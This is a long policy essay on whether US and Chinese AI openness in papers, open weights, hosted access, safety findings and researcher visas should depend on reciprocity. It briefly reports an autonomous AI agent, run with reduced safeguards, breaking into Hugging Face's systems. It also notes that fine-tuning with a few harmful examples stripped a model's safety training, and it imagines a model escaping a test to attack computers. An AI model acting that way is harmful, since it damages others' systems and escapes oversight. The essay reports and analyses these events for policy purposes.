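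Closing can also convince the target that it should not depend on the other side. In 1960, during an ideological quarrel, the Soviet Union withdrew more than a thousand technical experts from China, and China tested an atomic bomb four years later without them. According to the Quincy Institute, American restrictions on Chinese telecoms and chip companies helped persuade Beijing that others could use its technological dependence against it. The institute adds that Chinese leaders still want foreign partners because they remember the harm isolation did. They respond by looking for partners who are less able to cut them off.

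These cases are too few and too different to support a success rate, and I have chosen none at random.

### Were China's 2026 controls retaliation?

Most of the evidence suggests that China did not draft its October 2026 export list in response to American restrictions, so Washington is less likely to get the list withdrawn by easing them.

The commerce ministry's statement that the revision was routine is weak evidence, since it might say so even if the revision were retaliation, especially a few weeks after a summit. But Beijing does not always hide retaliation. In October 2025 a ministry spokesman openly connected the rare earth controls to the new American rule.

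The list's contents are better evidence of its purpose than the ministry's description. Twelve of the 40 technologies concern solar power, an industry that China dominates, and five concern biomedicine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Rules on solar cells are a poor answer to American limits on AI, and look more like an attempt to protect China's lead in solar. Chinese analysts told the Global Times that the catalogue had to change because China now exports technology as well as importing it.

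The AI entries include tools that write malicious code or find software vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reported that the ministry partly wanted to prevent misuse of such tools against critical infrastructure. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes how, as Chinese models approach the frontier, each open release puts dangerous abilities beyond Beijing's control as well as Washington's. This concern would remain even if America lifted all its restrictions.

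Other motives for closing lie somewhere between security and rivalry. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that Chinese regulators had asked leading AI and chip companies how to stop Western buyers from acquiring the country's best technology and start-ups. This fits Beijing's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus, and it is a response to American buying rather than American closure. The Straits Times reported in July that American models such as Mythos had increased Beijing's wish to safeguard its own. In that case American progress influenced Beijing, and American secrecy may have played no part.

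Retaliation may still be part of the motive. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not cutting off its models but is showing that it could. The start-ups and research institutes that now build on those models would suffer most if it did. On this reading, the draft gives China the kind of threat that some Americans want for the United States. The ministry left room to apply the draft lightly, since open-source exports, joint research with foreign resources and work on international standards could all qualify for easier treatment, including automatic licences.

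Domestic and security concerns therefore seem to be behind most of the draft. An American offer of reciprocal openness would not remove those concerns, but it might influence how generously officials grant licences.

### Leverage or a spiral

Supporters of conditional access can draw a strong argument from the game. If the open state shares whatever happens, the closed state saves c every period by withholding and loses nothing, so it has no reason to change. Only a response that depends on its conduct can give it one, and that response need not be a complete closure. The Quincy Institute finds that China's leaders treat foreign contact as useful even while they regard dependence as dangerous. The exchange agreement of 1958 and the rare earth truce of 2025 show that rivals do bargain over access when each holds something the other wants. Open publication may also be hard to defend to American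 voters if officials never ask for anything in return.

The argument holds where an open state can deny something valuable to one other state. It is much weaker for published research, where b(1 − L) may be small and h large. A threat also loses force once the open state carries it out, because the closed state then invests in substitutes. This reduces b for the next round and leaves the open state with less to offer when it wants to bargain again.

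The main objection is that both sides end up closing. During the rare earth dispute, Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, judged that the escalation would accelerate if the United States used more of its leverage. In July 2026 the consultancy Trivium China described Beijing as moving to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad just as Washington moved to limit their spread into the United States. Each government can describe its measures as defensive.

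Lawfare published a related objection to Ryan Fedasiuk's proposed sanctions on Chinese laboratories and a similar plan by Joe Khawam. The objection is that such penalties can restrict what Chinese developers obtain, but also strengthen the system of state rewards that drives them to acquire American technology. While Washington debated penalties, Chinese cities were competing to subsidise AI, and Beijing was handing out vouchers for computing power. The objection is persuasive against sanctions meant to change China's policy, but less so against penalties for fraud, which may be worth having to deter individual companies even if Beijing's policy stays the same.

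Mutual closure is also hard to leave. If both states are withholding research, a state that shares alone gets −c, so neither wants to go first. A state that receives plenty of leaked research has even less reason to open, because it gets Lb while sharing nothing. One state has to open at a loss and hope that the other follows, as a generous player does in Axelrod and Wu's study.

American policy on chips shows how an offer to reopen can lose its value. In January 2026 Washington cleared Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, for sale to China. That month Chinese customs officers received instructions to block it, according to the newsletter AI Central. By then Beijing had put $47.5 billion into a fund for its own chip industry, and Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips at home. Chips are harder to replace than published methods,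 so an offer to reopen published research after a long closure might be worth even less to Beijing.

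## Which kinds of AI research could be made conditional?

Some outputs of AI research are better suited to conditional sharing than others, because they differ in how easily a state can withhold them from one rival, how much leaks anyway, and how much withholding them harms the state's own country. Safety findings are unusual because a state may benefit from its rival reading them.

### Papers

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the standard analysis in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which distinguishes openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run because it spreads useful methods. He worried more about the period when developers come close to very advanced AI. If everyone can then read the leader's methods, the leader has little head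 start, and a developer that pauses to make its system safe may lose to one that does not. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good in both periods.

Bostrom was concerned with the leader's head start over everyone else. A state that wants to shut out one rival has a harder task, because anyone can read a published paper. Its laboratories can only delay publication, leave out details or share the work privately with a chosen group.

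Delaying publication hurts some readers more than others. Suppose a laboratory holds a paper back for six months, as Google DeepMind does with some of its work, and a rival works out the method after four. The rival loses four months, and a university group that could not have worked out the method itself loses six. A government could offer to end such delays if another state reopened its databases, but everyone else would have to wait while the two sides bargained.

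Leaving out details has a similar drawback. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to remove the methods from two papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. The board wanted the full versions shared privately with scientists who had a good reason to see them, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified. One team had worked with a virus from Indonesia, which had just won its campaign for countries that supply viruses to share in the benefits. The board changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts, and both journals published the methods in 2012.

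In 1939, physicists tried to keep research within a group. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions so that Germany would not learn from their work. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and others saw little point in keeping quiet. But American journals started withholding such papers in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading names in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

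Secrets also become harder to keep as a group grows. If each of 20 laboratories has a 5% chance of leaking a method within a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance that none leaks it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Laboratories could still form a reciprocal club, exchanging drafts before publication and expelling any member that stopped contributing. This would suit methods that take enormous training runs to discover, because outsiders could not quickly rediscover them. But the companies that make such discoveries compete with one another and have little reason to swap them. American universities also face a legal obstacle, because a project that accepts limits on its members' nationality can lose the fundamental research exclusion.

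Conferences can exclude authors but not readers. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS told authors that the conference could not review or publish work from institutions under American sanctions, and linked to a government search tool that covered many Chinese technology companies. The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed body, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend. Within days the organisers said they had gone further than the law required, and limited the rule to the Treasury Department's list of blocked persons, which covers far fewer Chinese companies. The engineering society IEEE made a similar reversal in 2019, after barring Huawei employees from reviewing papers.

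Rules like these do little to keep research from China, because a researcher in Shanghai can still read every paper the conference accepts. They mostly deprive the conference's own readers of Chinese work. They make little sense as a response to a closed state, since they turn away research that the state's scientists were willing to share.

### Open weights

Some developers use licences to limit open weights by country. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, gives people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the models that can read images. Tencent, a Chinese company, has released Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Neither company was asking for anything in return. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and Tencent probably set its limits for a similar reason.

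Licence terms that exclude a rival state are hard to enforce, because copies spread and users can build a new model from the files under another name. The developer has to find out about a breach and then sue, perhaps in the courts of the state it wanted to exclude. It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, so someone who never agreed to the licence may not have to follow it. Large companies with lawyers and foreign assets usually comply. An army can ignore the terms, as Meta found when Chinese military researchers used Llama 2. Such a licence would therefore mostly affect the rival state's law-abiding companies. It could also bring the weights back under American export law if it stopped users from passing them on.

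### A model of who withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of the choice between releasing weights and keeping them back. In the model, a laboratory has an AI system that could help both attackers and defenders, for instance in computer security. The laboratory has four options:

- keep the system behind hosted access;
- give it to selected defenders first and release the weights later;
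- release the weights at once with safeguards;
- release them at once with few restrictions.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can strip the safeguards from open weights. The safeguards still deter many casual attackers.

If the laboratory withholds the weights, adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the hosted model, build their own or wait for a foreign release. Each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that it has none after t years is e^(−λt). An immediate release therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the system is to that group. For a given q, a group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more from a release.

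Commey's main result is that restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the system is equally useful to both (q = 1), a release adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders', so withholding it holds the defenders back more.

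This does not prove that release is better, because the result reverses if defenders are the faster group. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability after a year as to the defenders'. The result can also reverse if the system is much more useful for attack than for defence. Casual attackers gain almost the full value of a release because they have few ways to find a substitute. A laboratory also cannot recall released weights if it later discovers a danger.

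Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Hosted access was best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3% when they were wider.

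Early access for defenders helps only if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute. Suppose defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year head start would then have an 11% chance of working. Real head starts are often much shorter. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 eleven days before it released the weights, and Meta and DeepSeek have released weights on the day they announced a model.

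The most important case for reciprocity is a state that already has an equivalent system. Withholding deprives that state of nothing, so the laboratory only has to weigh the benefits of release to defenders and other users against the added casual misuse and the fact that a release cannot be undone. This is the case in the sharing game where everything leaks, and a threat to withhold has no effect.

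The model cannot show what a threat might win in bargaining, because its adversaries never change their behaviour in response to the laboratory's policy. It also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas a strong Chinese release would reach both at once. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, withholding an American model delays most users by only a few months, provided they can run a substitute. Commey notes that nobody has measured how long real adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes.

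### The dispute over Chinese weights

Kimi K3's release revived a different proposal in Washington, to restrict Americans' use of Chinese models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

On 20 July the news site Axios described measures that US officials had considered. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had looked at placing several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The NSA and the White House cyber office had considered security warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models. 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026) adds that the White House had considered an executive order that would have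 let companies use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for leaked data. The Commerce Department had also circulated draft rules based on its supply-chain powers, but officials stopped them because they feared harm to innovation.

*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that an outright ban on Chinese models would be nearly impossible to enforce, since anyone can download the files. The Entity List is also a poor tool, because it governs what Americans supply to a listed company, and someone who downloads weights from a public website supplies nothing. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, to the list in January 2025, and Americans still use GLM. A listing would work mainly by making companies worry about legal risk. One of Axios' sources expected a "chilling effect" even from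 measures that fell short of a ban.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the list over distillation. American policy instead combined bans on government purchases with support for American open models, while companies strengthened their technical defences. The dispute is partly commercial. One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months a leading AI laboratory or its allies suggested banning open models, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed ones. Chinese experts quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) attributed the proposals to fear of losing a technological monopoly. That response is to be expected in a state newspaper, but American critics also warned that a ban would encourage monopolies.

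None of these measures would be reciprocal. China shares more open-weight models than it receives, so restricting them would penalise Chinese developers for the openness that American supporters of reciprocity want. The better argument for restrictions is security risks, such as hidden flaws and dependence on a foreign supplier, and that argument would apply however much China shared.

### Can restricting weights make AI less safe?

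In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. OpenAI later identified the model mainly responsible as an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, according to *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026). The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which they ran on their own computers to keep the evidence private.

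The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct defenders at a bad moment, but it does not show that open weights would have prevented the break-in, or how often such refusals happen. Commey points out that a provider could also solve the problem by giving identified emergency teams a mode with fewer refusals, or by privately giving them a model to run themselves.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects that if countries that cannot train their own leading models lose access to open weights and have no supervised alternative, people there will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies and smugglers, where regulators see less of what they do. As evidence, Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools.

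These examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns model weights, and evasion does not mean that the total danger has risen. A control that most attackers respect may still be useful. Gomes makes the stronger point that safeguards can be removed even when a model's weights are secret. Researchers removed the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own customisation service, using ten harmful examples and spending less than $0.20.

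Some advocates of caution would rather make open models harder to corrupt than stop their release. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Gardels in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that he worried about the spread of open models, assumed that Beijing did too, and wanted safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Developers do not yet know how to build such safeguards reliably, so anyone who releases a very capable model today has to assume that some users will remove them.

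### Hosted access

Hosted access is the easiest output to make conditional, because the supplier keeps the model and can refuse customers or cut them off later. Companies block internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards from countries they do not serve. OpenAI asks some business customers for an identity document from a supported country before they can use certain advanced models through its programming interface.

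Each check can miss customers the supplier meant to exclude. A user can route traffic through another country or buy access from a reseller. A Chinese firm can avoid Anthropic's ownership rule by holding slightly less than half of a foreign partner. An identity document shows who opened an account, but not who pays for it or where the answers go. The checks can also block people nobody meant to exclude, such as a Chinese dissident in Shanghai.

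Suppliers therefore also watch how customers behave. According to Zhou, in October 2026 Anthropic changed how Claude handles conversations to make distillation harder. Customers can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation, which had been one way to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. These measures do not depend on knowing a customer's nationality, so a false identity does not defeat them.

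There is some evidence that tighter limits work. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new American rules on overseas data centres, were delaying Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites sources who said Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Both limits tightened at about the same time, so these reports do not show how much of the delay came from the safeguards on hosted models. Moonshot's estimate concerns computing power, which a government can cut off far more completely than it can cut off a model's answers.

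A supplier that cuts off foreign customers loses sales, and its country loses trust if customers elsewhere fear that they will be next. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy when a Commerce Department order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. They recommend that countries without leading AI companies negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said the episode had led many governments to look at open-weight models because nobody can take them away. Chinese developers supply most of the strongest open-weight models, so an American cut-off can increase demand for Chinese models.

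A reciprocal rule for hosted access could resemble a trade agreement. Each government would let the other's companies sell access to their models, and either could suspend the arrangement if the other broke it. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to start serving China. They would also have to pass Beijing's security assessments for public AI services and follow its content rules, which they might refuse to do.

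A narrower exchange looks more practical. Each government could give the other's testing institute a monitored account, with a fixed token allowance, for studying its own companies' newest models. Either government could shut off access within minutes. The main difficulty with trading papers or datasets is deciding what they are worth, and this exchange avoids it. But an institute could use its account to collect model outputs for distillation (training another model on them), and neither government currently has the power to offer every company's models.

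### Safety findings

A safety finding is a result that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. An accident in one country can do damage in others, so a state may gain by giving its safety findings to a rival. Suppose a finding would lower the chance of a serious accident in the rival's laboratories by p. The accident would do D in damage to the sharing state, and sharing the finding would make that state lose c in advantage. The state gains from sharing if p × D is greater than c, even if the rival never shares anything. For example, if p is one percentage point and D is 500 units, the state gains as long as c is below 5 units. Leakage weakens a threat to withhold findings, but it does good here because it can also make accidents less likely.

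The United States followed this reasoning in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both sides benefited from preventing an accidental escalation. The early devices were also simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets, so c was low.

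Some AI safety work has a much higher c because it also makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This reduces harmful answers, but it also helped turn language models into useful products. Testers measuring the most a model can do may tell it to "think step by step", which also improves its performance on many ordinary tasks. A rival that receives such methods may become both safer and stronger. It may also take more risks because it feels safer, which reduces p.

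Other safety work exposes a country's weaknesses. To estimate how much damage AI could do to its digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know in detail how that infrastructure works. In a joint project, a partner could also hide a flaw in software that both governments would later rely on.

Bucknall and colleagues compared these risks across four areas of possible cooperation, and found two of them less difficult:

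- **Verification.** This means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used. A way to check the figure teaches a rival little about building a better model.
- **Protocols.** Shared safety procedures and definitions mostly write down what both sides already know.
- **Infrastructure.** A shared computing cluster could train dangerous models as well as safe ones.
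- **Evaluations.** Tests for dangerous abilities can reveal sensitive knowledge, or give a rival a way to measure its progress towards those abilities.

They did not reject cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, and some work in both areas carries little risk. A test for biased answers, for example, reveals no military secrets.

A test of Kimi K3 shows that governments can study a rival's model without a formal exchange. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the results, K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks involving real flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability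 to run any code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary customer could do with those models.

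The two governments published these results for everyone, including Moonshot and the Chinese authorities. Sharing them without reciprocity seems sensible, because Beijing can learn from the scores how dangerous a Chinese model is, but nobody can learn from them how to carry out the attacks. The attack methods and the full record of the tests would be much more sensitive.

Open weights make this sort of work easier. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, two researchers on AI governance, argued in The Wire China that open models are a good place for the two countries to start cooperating, because each can inspect the other's models without having to trust the other. They proposed a regular working group of technical and policy experts. If either government closed its strongest models to gain leverage, it would also remove the easiest way for the two sides to check each other's claims.

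The AI dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in September 2026 will test how far official cooperation can go. Their summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in control of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). The governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing such models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Sharing how to run and report tests would be close to the low-risk work on protocols, but sharing the most revealing tests themselves would be riskier.

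The planned US-China channel for warnings about serious AI incidents is reciprocal in that either side could use it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by 17 November who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. Making each warning conditional on the other side's last one would be a mistake. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked computers in China, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington would want to explain quickly, even if China had kept quiet about its own earlier accident.

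Conditions make more sense for information that helps a rival even if the rival behaves badly. Schmidt proposed a "no-surprise rule", under which each side would tell the other before training something completely new at the frontier of AI. If only one state gave notice, it would reveal its plans and learn nothing about its rival's. Inspections raise the same problem. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with it by letting members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. An agreement on AI could set similar limits on what inspectors may see in a data centre.

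| Output | Can one state be shut out? | What exclusion costs | What a reciprocal rule could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | No, once they are public | Readers everywhere wait or lose the details, and those who cannot rediscover the method lose most | Laboratories in a small club swap drafts before publication and expel members that stop contributing |
| Open weights | No, because licences by country bind weakly | Defenders, universities and poorer countries lose a model they can run and inspect themselves | Each side makes its next release depend on the other's last one, although everyone else would be waiting too |
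| Hosted access | Largely, though false accounts, resellers and copied answers get through | Lost sales, and lost trust among customers who fear the same treatment | Each side gives the other's testers a monitored account of equal size, and can close it |
| Safety findings | Only while they are secret | A higher risk of an accident that harms both sides | General findings and warnings go to everyone without conditions, while sensitive tests, training plans and inspections are exchanged like for like |

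## Should a researcher's access depend on what their government does?

A government can refuse a visa or a laboratory post to one researcher without shutting out anyone else, but that researcher is rarely the person who closed a database or drafted an export list. Anyone making a moral case for reciprocity conditions has to explain why that researcher should lose access because of other people's decisions.

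### The argument from fair play

The most promising explanation is the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). Hart argued that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. In 1964, the American political philosopher John Rawls added conditions. The scheme must be just, benefit everyone, and depend on nearly everyone's cooperation. Contributing must require some sacrifice, and it must be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing. People who accept the benefits of such a scheme then have a duty to do their part.

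Open science works in much the same way. A laboratory that publishes gives up a head start but benefits because other laboratories publish too. A state that collects foreign papers and keeps its own results at home gets that benefit without giving up anything. Unlike the argument from game theory, this one does not depend on the threat of closure changing the state's conduct. If the state has cheated, others are entitled to stop sharing with it.

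Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed it. Nozick argued that you need not give up a day when your turn comes, because you never agreed to the scheme. Otherwise people could place you under an obligation by giving you things you had not asked for.

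A. John Simmons, another American philosopher, later distinguished receiving a benefit from accepting it. Nozick's listener hears the music without any effort, but a laboratory has to find a paper, download it and rebuild the result. Users of open research therefore accept its benefits deliberately, so Nozick's example does not really cover them.

Nozick's objection is more persuasive when applied to the terms of release. Some software licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code too. Most AI papers and many open weights carry no such obligation. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which requires little more than a copyright notice. A publisher who could have asked for something in return but didn't has a weak claim to it later. Many AI companies also published because it helped them recruit, and Rawls's duty applies only where contributing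 requires a sacrifice.

Even if a state does owe something, it is a further question whether its researchers should bear the consequences. People sometimes do bear the consequences of what their governments do, as when taxpayers repay an old loan or exporters lose sales to a retaliatory tariff. The political theorist David Miller has defended a kind of national responsibility, but thinks it is easier to justify where citizens have a real say in what their state does. Chinese computer scientists cannot vote out the officials who restrict data. The cost of a loan is also spread over a whole population, whereas a visa ban falls on the few people who apply. Some of them have published all their work, which is as much as a scientist could fairly be expected to do. Others already need Beijing's permission to travel, so a foreign ban would penalise them a second time for a policy they did not choose.

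Fair play therefore supports bargaining with a state much better than it supports turning away that state's scientists.

### Findings as common property

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic statement of the opposing view in 1942. He wrote that scientific findings are "a product of social collaboration and are assigned to the community". Under this norm, discoverers may claim recognition but not ownership, and secrecy is a violation. Another of his norms, universalism, holds that a scientist's nationality or race has no bearing on whether a claim is true, and that scientific careers should be open to anyone with the talent.

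Scientists do not always live up to the ideals Merton described. Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and reported in 1974 that many saw some secrecy as useful, partly because it stopped rivals from taking their ideas. AI companies depart much further from the ideal. Merton's norms also give some support to a complaint against closed states, because a ministry that keeps research secret breaks the rule against secrecy. But the complaint applies to whoever keeps the secret, and a scientist who shares results has followed the rule, whatever the ministry does.

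UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on Open Science in November 2021. It allows proportionate and justified restrictions on access, and its list of acceptable grounds includes national security, privacy and intellectual property but not another country's secrecy. It also calls for "fair and reciprocal sharing" of scientific work, but in a passage about equity between researchers in rich and poor countries. The recommendation is not binding. The United States was not a UNESCO member when it was adopted, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

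The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". A 1966 treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, made a similar right binding on the states that ratified it. China ratified it in 2001, while the United States signed but never ratified it. Individuals hold this right, and they don't lose it because their government behaves badly.

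The right still leaves governments considerable freedom. It mainly concerns what a state owes the people under its authority, so Chinese scholars have a better claim against Beijing's restrictions than against American visa decisions. It does not entitle anyone to a job at OpenAI. It is a strong objection to keeping published findings from foreigners but a weak one to refusing them a particular post.

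### Countries outside the quarrel

Under any version of the fair-play argument, researchers in third countries owe nothing. If American laboratories delayed their papers to put pressure on Beijing, a university group in Kenya would wait as long as one in Shanghai, although Kenya had broken no bargain. Governments can exempt third countries from limits on visas or hosted models, but not from a decision not to publish a paper.

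Even where exemptions are possible, officials do not always make them. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models applied to foreign nationals generally (Associated Press, 2026). A US entry ban, expanded on 1 January 2026, covers students from dozens of countries, including Nigeria but not China. Stony Brook University warned its students in *Presidential Proclamation* that newcomers from the listed countries who had no visa by that date would probably not get one. The government justified the ban by citing vetting problems and visitors who overstay, so a Nigerian student could not escape it by pointing to their country's open science.

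A senator told a confirmation hearing in March 2026 that Canada, Germany, France and Japan have created faster visas to attract researchers leaving the United States. These third countries would probably gain people from an American rule against Chinese researchers, but they would still lose access to any papers that American laboratories withheld.

### Who stays in the United States

A common argument for excluding Chinese researchers is that America trains them and China gets the benefit. The best evidence against it is a Carnegie study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which found that 87 of 100 Chinese AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. The study drew its sample from 175 randomly chosen papers accepted at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, and counted authors as Chinese if they had taken their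 first degree in China. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors at American universities, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts.

The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies and two took senior jobs at large technology firms. Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. If one returnee can build a leading laboratory, the share who return is an incomplete measure of the loss. But nobody could have identified Yang in advance by nationality, because the 87 who stayed were also Chinese.

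The Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek seems to suggest the opposite. It found that 70.3% of DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and that most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States went back. But the study covers only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it does not show what share of Chinese researchers leave America.

Sheehan and Zhuang's sample had only 100 people, so the true rate could easily be seven points higher or lower. Its members were also established researchers who had arrived before most of the recent restrictions. An older CSET study found a similar rate for students, with 91% of Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States still there five years later.

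The United States has more reason to worry about how many researchers come in the first place. American institutions employed or taught 59% of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang think a growing proportion of talented Chinese researchers never leave China.

Across all the sciences, more ethnically Chinese scientists are moving from overseas posts to China. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* cites a study in which the number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Some of that growth is because more Chinese scientists work abroad now than in 2004.

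### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

The Justice Department's China Initiative (2018–2022) offers some evidence of how suspicion affects people who have done nothing wrong. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues traced scientists' moves through the affiliations on more than 200 million papers and surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Departures rose by 75% after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

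The survey received 1,304 replies between December 2021 and March 2022. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023), a news summary, reports that 72% of respondents felt unsafe, more than a third felt unwelcome, and 86% found it harder to recruit top foreign students than five years earlier. According to the Stanford summary, 61% had thought about leaving the United States and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants.

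The survey probably overstates the fear somewhat, because worried people had more reason to reply. Two of its authors also chair a committee of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the initiative. Many more scientists think about leaving than leave. The finding about grants matters more, because counts of departures miss the loss of scientists who stay but stop applying for federal money. Congress is considering a similar programme under another name (Ritti, 2026, *House bill brings fresh debate over trade secret theft in academia*).

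### Visas and laboratory access in 2025 and 2026

The US government has tried many restrictions on foreign researchers in the past two years. By early December 2026, several were in force, judges or officials had stopped others, and some were only proposals.

A proclamation from May 2020, still in force, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from student and exchange visas if they have ever worked or studied at an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", which uses civilian science for military ends. The PIE News described a student in the fifth year of an American doctorate on AI in transport who visited family in China and could not get a visa to return. The ban's scope may be growing. In June 2026 the Pentagon published a new list of "Chinese military companies" that includes Alibaba and Baidu. *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa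 Denials*, an article by the immigration law firm Law and Border, warns that ties to those companies may now lead to a visa refusal.

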